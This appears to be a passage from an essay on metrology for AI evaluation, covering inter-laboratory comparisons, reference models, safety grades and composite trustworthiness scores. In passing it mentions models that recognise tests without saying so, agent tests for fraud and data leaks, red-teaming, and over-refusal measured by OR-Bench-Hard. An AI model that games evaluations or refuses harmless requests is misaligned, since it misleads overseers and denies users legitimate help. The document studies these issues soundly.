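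On reading comprehension, the American and British scores differ by 9.4 points, about nine times the expanded uncertainty. Here the institutes had deliberately prompted the model differently. The Americans wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, whereas the British gave it basic instructions and no examples. Both scores can be right, since each measures the model's performance under a different method of prompting. A buyer who saw only "82.7 ± 0.3" could not tell that another competent institute had got 73.3.

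The AI institutes reached agreement by comparing everything openly, which the organisers of a kilogram comparison would avoid. Under the usual rules, an institute with an odd result may check its own arithmetic, but it isn't told how far off it is or in which direction, because it might then stop looking for mistakes as soon as its result matched the others. Open comparison was a sensible way to find bugs in a first attempt, but the final agreement is little evidence of how well the institutes would agree next time. The institutes themselves suggested registering the method before future tests.

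### Later exercises with a different design

The later exercises were larger but compared laboratories less directly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports an exercise on models' safeguards in which native speakers from the participating institutes covered languages from Cantonese to Telugu. Nine institutes then joined a two-part exercise on AI agents, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

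In one part, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages to test whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. Other institutes translated the tasks and judged the outputs. The larger model behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language. Each language had its own translation and mostly its own judges, so the spread reflects both the model's behaviour and differences between the teams. Seah and colleagues acknowledge both problems. For example, some judges marked every output as a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to mark outputs as impossible to assess.

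Even the English result for this model differs between chapters, at 57.1% in the Canadian one and 60% in the French one. If the judges had marked eight tasks as impossible to assess, excluding those tasks from the total could account for the difference (89 of 156 or 89 of 148). A laboratory would have to state in the definition whether such tasks count towards the total, as with the choice between 960 and 1,000 for the bracket sorter.

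In the other part, the British, European Union and Australian institutes ran two downloadable models on 119 hacking puzzles. They started from common settings, and each institute then varied different ones. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no clear effect on the success rate. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, had a large effect on one model, whose average score on one benchmark fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The other model was less sensitive. Seah and colleagues suspect that that model's other settings limited the randomness by excluding improbable words. Two laboratories could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still have tested under different conditions.

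Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each of the Network's ten members did in its three published exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from judging outputs to designing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model. Their main concern is who holds authority over evaluations, but the finding also matters for measurement, because when one institute runs the model for everyone, the others can check its judgments but can't reveal a fault in its set-up. In the kilogram comparison, by contrast, all ten participants determined a mass with their own equipment.

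### What could serve as a reference material

A reference material is a substance or object stable and uniform enough for laboratories to use as a common reference. If it also has a certified value with an uncertainty, a laboratory can calibrate an instrument with it. A frozen language model seems an ideal candidate because, unlike a steel weight, it can be copied exactly, and two laboratories can use a checksum to check that they have the same file.

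To get answers from the file, though, a laboratory has to run it on particular hardware with particular software. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance that the International Network published in July, lists many ways in which this can alter the model. A provider may store the parameters with fewer digits to save money, accept only shorter inputs, or format conversations wrongly. Companies that offer the same model can therefore deliver materially different capabilities. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests from different customers. Models that a company offers only over the internet are worse candidates for reference standards, since the company can change or withdraw them and outsiders have no file to check.

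A held-out question set, which its owner keeps secret, has different weaknesses. Its text doesn't change, but the correct answers may, as when an airline revises its baggage rules. Each use also risks a leak, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers. A hardness block wears out similarly, since each indentation takes up some of its surface. A set with stable questions can still become too easy to distinguish between the leading models.

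A reference model is more useful for finding faults in a laboratory's set-up than for calculating corrections. If the institutes agreed that Llama-3.1 405B scores 96.4% on the mathematics questions when everything works, a laboratory that got 89.9% would know that its set-up had a problem. If the instrument were a balance, the laboratory could add a correction to every later reading. But adding 6.5 points to every AI model's score would be a mistake, because a model that writes its answers in a form the software recognises never lost those points. Clinical chemists call a reference material commutable if it responds to a change of method in the same way as patients' samples do. An old, terse model is probably not commutable with a new one that reasons at length, because a limit on the length of answers would affect only the new one.

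NAAIMES recommends a rough check of this kind, in which evaluators confirm that their early results are broadly consistent with the scores that developers or others have published, and investigate any large discrepancy. But they are meant to run this check on an "exploratory" set, which the guidance suggests might contain two to five questions. A model that normally answers 90% of questions correctly gets all five right 59% of the time. If faulty software reduced its accuracy to 80%, it would still get all five right 33% of the time, so five questions can hardly reveal the fault. Reducing the standard uncertainty to half a percentage point takes about 3,600 questions. Fewer would be enough if the developer had published its model's answer to each question, because the evaluator could then compare the answers question by question.

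### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, uses reference models in AILuminate, a chatbot safety test it released in December 2024. The test sends a chatbot thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and a group of language models flags the responses that break the rules. MLCommons compares the chatbot's share of violating responses with that of a reference system it built from openly available models.

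| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's |

The ratio behind the lower four grades has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one chatbot has a third as many violations as another on these prompts. The grades are only ordinal, so a step from "good" to "very good" can mean a reduction from 0.51 to 0.49 times the reference's rate, or from 1.4 to 0.2. The top grade, unlike the others, depends on a fixed percentage instead of the reference.

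Suppose 1% of the reference system's responses break the rules and 0.45% of a chatbot's do, which earns the chatbot a grade of "very good". If MLCommons later adopted a better reference with 0.5%, the same chatbot would have 0.9 times as many violations as the reference and drop to "good". Nobody could convert the old grade without knowing the percentage behind it. The kilogram's reference changes too, but the committee publishes the size of each change, so anyone can convert an old mass by subtracting 5 µg.

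The data are also too imprecise for such sharp boundaries. With 12,000 prompts, 0.45% is 54 violations, and chance alone gives that number a standard uncertainty of about 7. The limit for "very good" would be 60, less than one standard uncertainty away. Errors by the judging models don't cancel out in the ratio either, even when the judges treat both systems alike. If they wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless responses from every system, a chatbot with a true rate of 0.4% appears to have 0.6%, and the reference appears to have 1.2% instead of 1%. The ratio then rises from 0.4 to 0.5, which is the boundary.

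### The July 2026 guidance and its open questions

NAAIMES's guidance is meant to make results comparable through documentation and common practices. It doesn't use a reference system or limit how far two evaluators' results may differ. Under the guidance, evaluators should always use the same scoring rules for every model they compare. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their purpose. If they adjust prompts, they should do so on separate questions and keep the final test questions unseen until the end. They should also record the model's version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code, so that someone else can repeat the test.

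With such records, the American and British institutes could have seen at once why their reading scores differed, but they would still have had to decide which score to report. The guidance covers automated tests of language models with existing questions, which is probably the easiest place to start. It does not cover interpreting results, building new tests, trying to break a model's safeguards, or most of the special problems of testing agents.

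It also lists open questions, including whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, what an evaluator with little money should do first, and how to detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Earlier in the year, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed further disagreements among the members and the companies they had met, including how much to publish and how to test a whole system instead of the model inside it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes have since offered answers to some of these. Canada's institute, for example, argues for openness about methods but would withhold dangerous material such as questions about biological weapons. The Network plans to focus on agents next.

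### What the metrology institutes have taken on

The BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI* sets out the mandate, approved in February 2025, of a task group within the BIPM's forum on metrology and digitalisation. The group is to write a common vocabulary for metrologists and AI researchers, advise on good practice in traceability, uncertainty and bias, and examine what metrology can contribute to concepts such as robustness and explainability. It must also compare existing AI tests with the methods metrologists use to check whether products conform to requirements. By the end of June 2026 the group had met four times, and the BIPM listed no finished guidance from it.

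This mandate covers most of what AI testing lacks, but it does not itself enable laboratories to calibrate anything. The United Kingdom has launched a Centre for AI Measurement and China issued a roadmap for AI metrology in 2026, but these are likewise commitments to develop methods. Evidence that either has succeeded would be a published procedure, a reference with a stated value and uncertainty, and a comparison in which independent laboratories reproduced that value.

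NIST has delivered more than most, since anyone can already apply its statistical report on benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The report helps a laboratory analyse its own results, but it doesn't provide a reference that would reveal a faulty answer parser.

### Is a shared convention enough?

One could argue that AI testers should pick a reference without worrying about whether it is correct. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder, so that cylinder's mass was correct by definition. Even now a committee rule shifts the consensus value by 3 µg without disturbing trade or science. Hardness and octane numbers are also conventions. If every laboratory tested chatbots with the same questions, settings and grader, buyers could at least compare the results. Researchers could also find out whether those results predict anything, which is hard while two institutes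 get 73% and 83% for the same model.

Laboratories can agree on a result that is wrong. In the hacking exercise, one puzzle told the model to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". This error caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every laboratory that used the puzzle would tend to underestimate the model, and their agreement would make the low score look more trustworthy. A shared grader carries a larger risk. One of the models that judged the agents' behaviour disagreed with human judges in 23% to 41% of cases, depending on the language, and the judge models were usually more lenient than the humans. If all laboratories adopted that model as their standard grader, they might reproduce each other's safety scores almost perfectly while passing many agents that people would fail.

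Metrologists reduce this risk by comparing different methods. Before the latest comparison, Germany's PTB found that its software had miscalculated the background in X-ray measurements and so underestimated the oxygen on the surface of its silicon spheres. Correcting this and a related effect added about 15 µg. Stock and colleagues note that the same fault had affected PTB's results in the two previous comparisons. In 2021, PTB and Canada's NRC differed by 50 µg, nearly three times the combined standard uncertainty. The difference is now 28 µg. NRC's Kibble balance uses no silicon sphere, so PTB's error couldn't have affected it. Chinese Taipei's institute uses PTB's values for several properties of its sphere and calibrates its surface measurements with samples that PTB measured, so its agreement with PTB is weaker evidence that either is right.

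AI testers can make similar checks by having people grade a sample of the answers, asking another team to write new questions from the same specification, or comparing test scores with failures in use. These checks are less decisive than a Kibble balance, because human judges also disagree and there may be no single attribute for the methods to agree on. Without such checks, though, a test adopted by convention supports only claims about the test itself. "Less than half the reference system's violations on AILuminate" could be a good contract term, but a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for its patients needs evidence that violations in the test are related to harm on its wards.

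A convention must also be open to correction. The mass committee can limit each revision to 5 µg because its uncertainty is four times as large. A broken puzzle or a lenient grader can shift an AI score by several points, far more than the uncertainties that testers usually state, so the test's owners should correct such faults at once and publish the old and new scores side by side.

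## Combining attributes into one trustworthiness score

Even if every laboratory used the same tests of reliability, robustness and fairness, a buyer comparing two AI systems would have three results for each and might want a single score. The results are easy to average, but whether the average measures anything depends on whether trustworthiness is a single attribute that affects all three (making them reflective indicators) or only a name for their total (making them formative indicators).

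The readings of three thermometers in one oven are reflective indicators because the oven's temperature causes all three. They rise and fall together, and averaging them cancels some of their errors. If one thermometer breaks, the other two still measure the same temperature. The prices in a cost-of-living index are formative indicators. They needn't move together, and removing rent would change what the index measures.

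| | Reflective | Formative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The attribute causes the results | The results make up the index |
| Correlation between tests | Required | Not required |
| Effect of dropping a test | Less precision | A different index |
| Weights | Estimated from the data | Chosen by someone |
| Main evidence of validity | The tests agree | The index predicts something outside itself |

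Sühr and colleagues write a formative attribute as a weighted score of its indicators. Reflective and formative models also differ in how they represent error, according to *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025). A reflective indicator has measurement error, as when a thermometer reads a degree too high. A formative index instead has a "disturbance", which covers whatever its components leave out.

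### Do the tests vary together?

If a single attribute caused all the results, and the tests' errors were independent, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings (here, each test's correlation with the attribute). Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.56. If every test is scored so that higher is better, all the correlations should be positive.

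Safety tests don't show this pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who found that three attributes explained the differences between models much better than one, compared 134 models' levels on eight benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89), and both test whether models refuse harmful requests. But these models tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused requests (correlation 0.01).

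Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores would make the three benchmarks fit a single attribute fairly well, but that attribute is strictness, and few buyers want as much of it as possible. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard tests whether they answer harmless ones. A chatbot that refused everything would score 100% on the five and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 83% across those six.

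Psychologists sometimes explain partly separate abilities, such as vocabulary and spatial reasoning, by a general ability that influences them all. This works because the abilities correlate with each other. Truthfulness and strictness are nearly independent, so a general attribute can hardly have much influence on both, although strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' third attribute.

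Contextual harm may be partly an artefact. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for particular strings of text. A model that words its refusals in a standard way could do well on both for that reason alone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two attributes and three, and they offer the attributes' names only as summaries of the pattern.

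Even a single benchmark may mix several attributes. HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks, reports one mean score that people commonly read as a measure of a model's safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audited the suite and found that no single attribute accounts for models' responses to one of its benchmarks, HarmBench, so the overall mean can't isolate even the tendency to refuse harmful requests. This finding also complicates the approach of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who gave each model one level per benchmark before looking for attributes that might explain those levels.

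Correlations across models are indirect evidence, because models differ in many ways at once. Changing one model and testing it again gives more direct evidence. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) did this with low-rank factorization, which compresses a model by replacing large tables of numbers with products of smaller ones. Compression improved the privacy of training data and resistance to adversarial inputs, but it worsened ethics, fairness and leakage of personal information. If one attribute lay behind all these tests, we would expect their results to improve or worsen together.

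### Trustworthiness and general capability

Scores on different tests can also vary together because the single attribute behind them is capability rather than trustworthiness. A more capable model knows more and follows instructions better, so it may do better on tests of truthfulness or fairness even if its developer never worked on either.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this effect. They scored the capability of 26 chat models with a weighted sum of results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, choosing the weights that made the models differ most. This sum captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. MT-Bench, which researchers used to test alignment with human preferences, correlated with capability at 0.79. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at only 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench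 looked like another capability benchmark. Many other safety benchmarks also correlated highly with capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar for models that handle both images and text. General capability correlated with a combined trustworthiness score at 0.69, which means it accounts for about half of the variation in that score. The relation varied a good deal between attributes.

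These correlations depend on which models are in the pool. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds. A low correlation can also mislead, because a test whose results are mostly noise will correlate only weakly with any other test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) therefore checks 56 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, to see whether tests of the same concept agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other concepts (discriminant validity).

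On this evidence, the reflective reading may work for narrow attributes such as strictness in refusing, but it doesn't work for trustworthiness as a whole.

### Choosing the weights

Low correlations are no objection to a formative index. The difficulty is that someone has to choose its weights. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) gives scores for the language model Gemma-1.1-7B and five compressed versions of it. Two of the versions, one made with a method called SparseGPT and the other with one called Wanda, compare as follows on ethics and fairness:

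| Version | Ethics | Fairness | Equal weights | 80% ethics, 20% fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (SparseGPT, unstructured) | 81.12 | 38.43 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| W (Wanda, 4:8) | 74.87 | 54.50 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

Version W has the higher combined score if the two attributes count equally, but version S overtakes it once ethics counts for more than 72%. The test results give no reason to choose a weight above 72% over one below it.

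The study's own overall score is a plain average of four attributes, with privacy and robustness as the other two. W scores 61.4 and S scores 60.5, although S scores higher on every attribute except fairness. Cutting the weight on fairness from 25% to 20%, and sharing the difference equally among the other three attributes, puts S narrowly ahead.

When attributes are weighted equally, those on which systems differ more have more influence on the ranking. Across the six models, fairness scores span 30 points, while every other attribute spans less than 10. A common remedy is to rescale each attribute so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. With equal weights, S then beats W by 60 to 36. But the rescaled scores depend on which models are compared, so adding a seventh could change the order of the first six.

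Economists take the weights in a cost-of-living index from what households spend. The nearest equivalent for trustworthiness would be the cost of each kind of failure to a particular user. A hospital and a bracket factory would then have different weights and might rank the same systems differently, so anyone reporting a score would have to state whose costs it uses. The hospital could also check whether its score predicts anything, such as the number of incidents in the year after it buys a system.

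### NIST's contextual robustness index

NIST's contextual robustness index shows how much a combined score can depend on its formula. NIST tried out the index in the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), for which five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The applications were chatbots with one or more of three tasks: planning a trip, planning a meal, or discussing a television series without giving away the plot. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that plot spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information because a leaked spoiler does no serious harm.

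Each application could undergo three kinds of test. In model testing, a script sent it fixed prompts, such as a request for a burger recipe for someone with a nut allergy. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it normally. Annotators then judged the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) combines these results in a "measurement tree", with individual answers at the bottom and each higher level summarising the one below. The published trees draw on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for greater risk, and the figure at the top is a risk score for "validity and reliability". Schwartz and colleagues had planned four dimensions at first and ten eventually, so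 the pilot combined several kinds of evidence but not yet the full range of trustworthiness attributes.

The trip planner, application A, has these scores:

| Test | Annotators | Users | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | None | 0.72 |
| Red teaming | 3.52 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| Field testing | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.36 |

The red-team figure of 2.88 is the mean of 3.52 and 2.24. The overall score is the maximum of the three combined figures, which is also 2.88.

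One level further down, the 2.24 is the mean of two questionnaire items, one about successful attacks (1.98) and one about irrelevant answers (2.50). The 3.52 is the mean of eight annotation items, including guardrail violations, where the application released something prohibited or withheld something permitted. Each questionnaire item therefore makes up a quarter of the red-team figure, and each annotation item only a sixteenth. Irrelevant answers count four times as much as guardrail violations because one group has two items and the other has eight, whether or not anyone intended that weighting. If the red-team score for guardrail violations rose from 3.87 to the maximum of 10 and nothing else changed, application A's overall score would rise only from 2.88 to 3.26.

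The choice between means and medians also affects the overall score. At this level, field testers' answers are combined using a median, and the others using a mean. The television application, B, has field-test questionnaire scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the median, application B's overall score is 4.29 and comes from field testing. With the mean, it would be 3.55 and come from red teaming.

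Schwartz and colleagues want to avoid a single score in which strengths hide unrelated weaknesses, and taking the maximum at the top level stops a good field test from offsetting a bad red-team result. But the maximum also favours results that are too high by chance. If three tests all had a true risk of 3 and a standard uncertainty of 0.5, the largest of the three results would average about 3.4. The meal planner, application C, scored 6.30 overall because that was its score in model testing, while it scored 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues note that some of the high scores behind the 6.30 come from small samples.

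### What the ratings allow

Field testers rated qualities such as accuracy from 1 to 7 and, for other questions, chose one of four degrees of agreement with a statement. Most of the published questionnaire scores fit a conversion in equal steps, where each step away from the best answer adds 1.67 points of risk on the seven-point scale and 3.33 on the four-point scale. Under that conversion, a tester who "disagrees" that a recipe conflicted with their diet, instead of "strongly" disagreeing, would add as much risk as one who rates the application's accuracy 5 out of 7, because the two scales have different numbers of options.

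If the ratings are only ordinal, NIST can count the answers in each category, report the median or the worst answer to a question, or state the share of field testers who rated accuracy at 4 or below. These summaries remain valid under any recoding that keeps the order, but a mean does not, as in the earlier example of recoded trust ratings. Taking the maximum of several tests doesn't require equal steps between ratings, but it does require a common order across tests, so that a 2.88 in red teaming is a greater risk than a 2.36 in field testing. The pilot puts all the tests on one scale, which presupposes such an order.

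Greenberg and colleagues use their trees to describe each application, not to rank the models, because the trees don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. The three published trees also concern different tasks. Even for trees with the same structure and formulas, they define only a partial order, in which one tree ranks at or below another only if it does so at every node. Two applications with overall scores of 2.88 and 4.29 could therefore be unranked if the first did worse on one item in the tree.

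Greenberg and colleagues are considering ways to estimate the score's uncertainty, such as bootstrapping (redrawing the answers at random many times to see how much the score changes). NIST (2025) also plans to explore weighting the indicators. According to a slide in NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, ARIA isn't designed for oversight, reporting or certification. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual on the components of an ARIA-style evaluation, which may lead others to build similar trees.

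### Guardrail violations before and after calibration

NIST reports two sets of counts for the question of whether an application violated its guardrails:

| Judgement | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | None listed |
| No determination | 223 | None listed |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Among the "yes" and "no" judgements, the share of violations falls from 29% to 18% after calibration. This may be because the conversations that went through calibration contained fewer violations, and not because annotators were too strict before it. The two columns can't cover the same set of judgements. Four annotators made the 964 judgements on only 508 conversations, so more than one often judged the same conversation. The 267 calibrated judgements are too few to cover every conversation even once.

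The first percentage also depends on the denominator. In the 223 cases without a determination, the annotator had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question. Leaving those out but keeping the 111 undecided cases gives 25% instead of 29%. Dividing by all 964 cases gives 19%, close to the 18% after calibration. To measure the effect of calibration, NIST would have to compare judgements of the same conversations before and after.

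In Schwartz and colleagues' design, annotators "calibrate" by discussing difficult cases and settling disagreements by consensus in a formal review. If they can't agree, NIST keeps their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote. This process can make annotators more consistent with each other. To calibrate them as a metrologist calibrates a balance, NIST would need conversations whose correct judgement it already knew.

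### What users think of a system

Field testers in the pilot also said how far they agreed with the statements "I trust the application" and "I can rely on the application". The published index leaves out both answers, which seems right. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) treat trust as a characteristic of the user and trustworthiness as a characteristic of the system. They want users to trust a system as much as it deserves and no more.

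The index averages users' opinions about accuracy and helpfulness with the annotators' judgements, which can hide a mismatch between how much trust a system deserves and how much people trust it. If annotators rate one application's risk at 6 and its users rate it at 2, and the ratings are reversed for a second application, both average 4. But people rely too much on the first and too little on the second, so the two need opposite remedies.

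The pilot's results contain such differences. The median field tester strongly disagreed that the television application had revealed spoilers, while annotators gave its field-test conversations a score of 3.26 for guardrail violations. The difference may arise partly because withholding permitted information also counts as a violation, and partly because someone who hasn't seen a series can't always recognise a spoiler. Misplaced trust can do more harm in other settings. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research in which laypeople often trusted ChatGPT's legal information too much.

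User surveys are still useful. A company that wants to know whether customers will use its chatbot should ask them, and it can report the answer as perceived trust. It can also check whether perceived trust changes with the chatbot's error rate, but only if it keeps the two figures separate.

### One score, a profile or an argument

A buyer can choose only one system and a regulator has to approve or refuse each one, so someone combines the results anyway. A published formula at least shows how they did it. Fixing the weights in advance also stops a supplier from choosing weights that favour the attributes it did best on. NIST names procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports, and many of them would struggle to compare a dozen separate metrics. These are good reasons for a buyer to use a score based on its own priorities, but weaker reasons for a regulator to impose one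 set of weights on hospitals, banks and factories alike.

The alternative is to publish a profile with a separate result for each attribute. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend this wherever tests measure different things, and ask evaluators to justify the weights in any combined score. A profile also doesn't hide how uneven the components are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed based their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a similar standard, and that 68% relied on single exchanges with a model. Adding such results together makes it harder to see which deserve attention.

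A profile can settle a choice without weights. In the study of compressed models, the original beats four of the five compressed versions on all four attributes, so a buyer who cares only about those attributes can rule out those four versions. Only the comparison with version W requires deciding how much fairness is worth. With more attributes, one system is less likely to be better on all of them, so buyers will need weights more often.

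Steinmetz and colleagues offer a different kind of profile, with four levels of "maturity" in each of five dimensions, including transparency and usability. To reach level 3 for performance, for example, developers must test the system systematically on the user's task and estimate at least one kind of uncertainty. The levels mostly describe how well people have studied the system, so a chatbot that gets 40% of questions right could reach the top level for performance if its developers know this figure precisely. That information is useful as long as readers don't take a high level to mean that the system is good.

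Pass/fail conformity also avoids weights. The buyer sets a minimum for each attribute and rejects any system that misses one. Article 15 of the AI Act works roughly like this, since excellent accuracy doesn't make up for poor cybersecurity. The method only requires that values can be ranked, so it suits ordinal attributes. But setting the minimums still requires a judgement about trade-offs, and the result doesn't distinguish a system that barely passes from one that passes easily. Test errors also accumulate. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 77% chance of passing all five, so using the guard bands discussed earlier on every test can leave suppliers with a high risk of having good systems rejected.

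Engineers of nuclear plants and railways often have to justify safety with a structured argument called an assurance case or safety case. An assurance case for a chatbot might start from the claim "this chatbot is acceptable for answering baggage questions" and divide it into smaller claims about accuracy, privacy, human backup and so on, each supported by evidence. A reviewer can challenge any step. This method suits trustworthiness well because some of the evidence, such as a plan for switching the chatbot off, isn't a quantity.

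The weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A total score would hardly have helped, since the same people would have supplied its components, but independent tests of the separate claims might have. An airline that makes an assurance case for its chatbot still has to measure how often the chatbot answers correctly and state the uncertainty, but it doesn't have to decide how many points of privacy a point of accuracy is worth.
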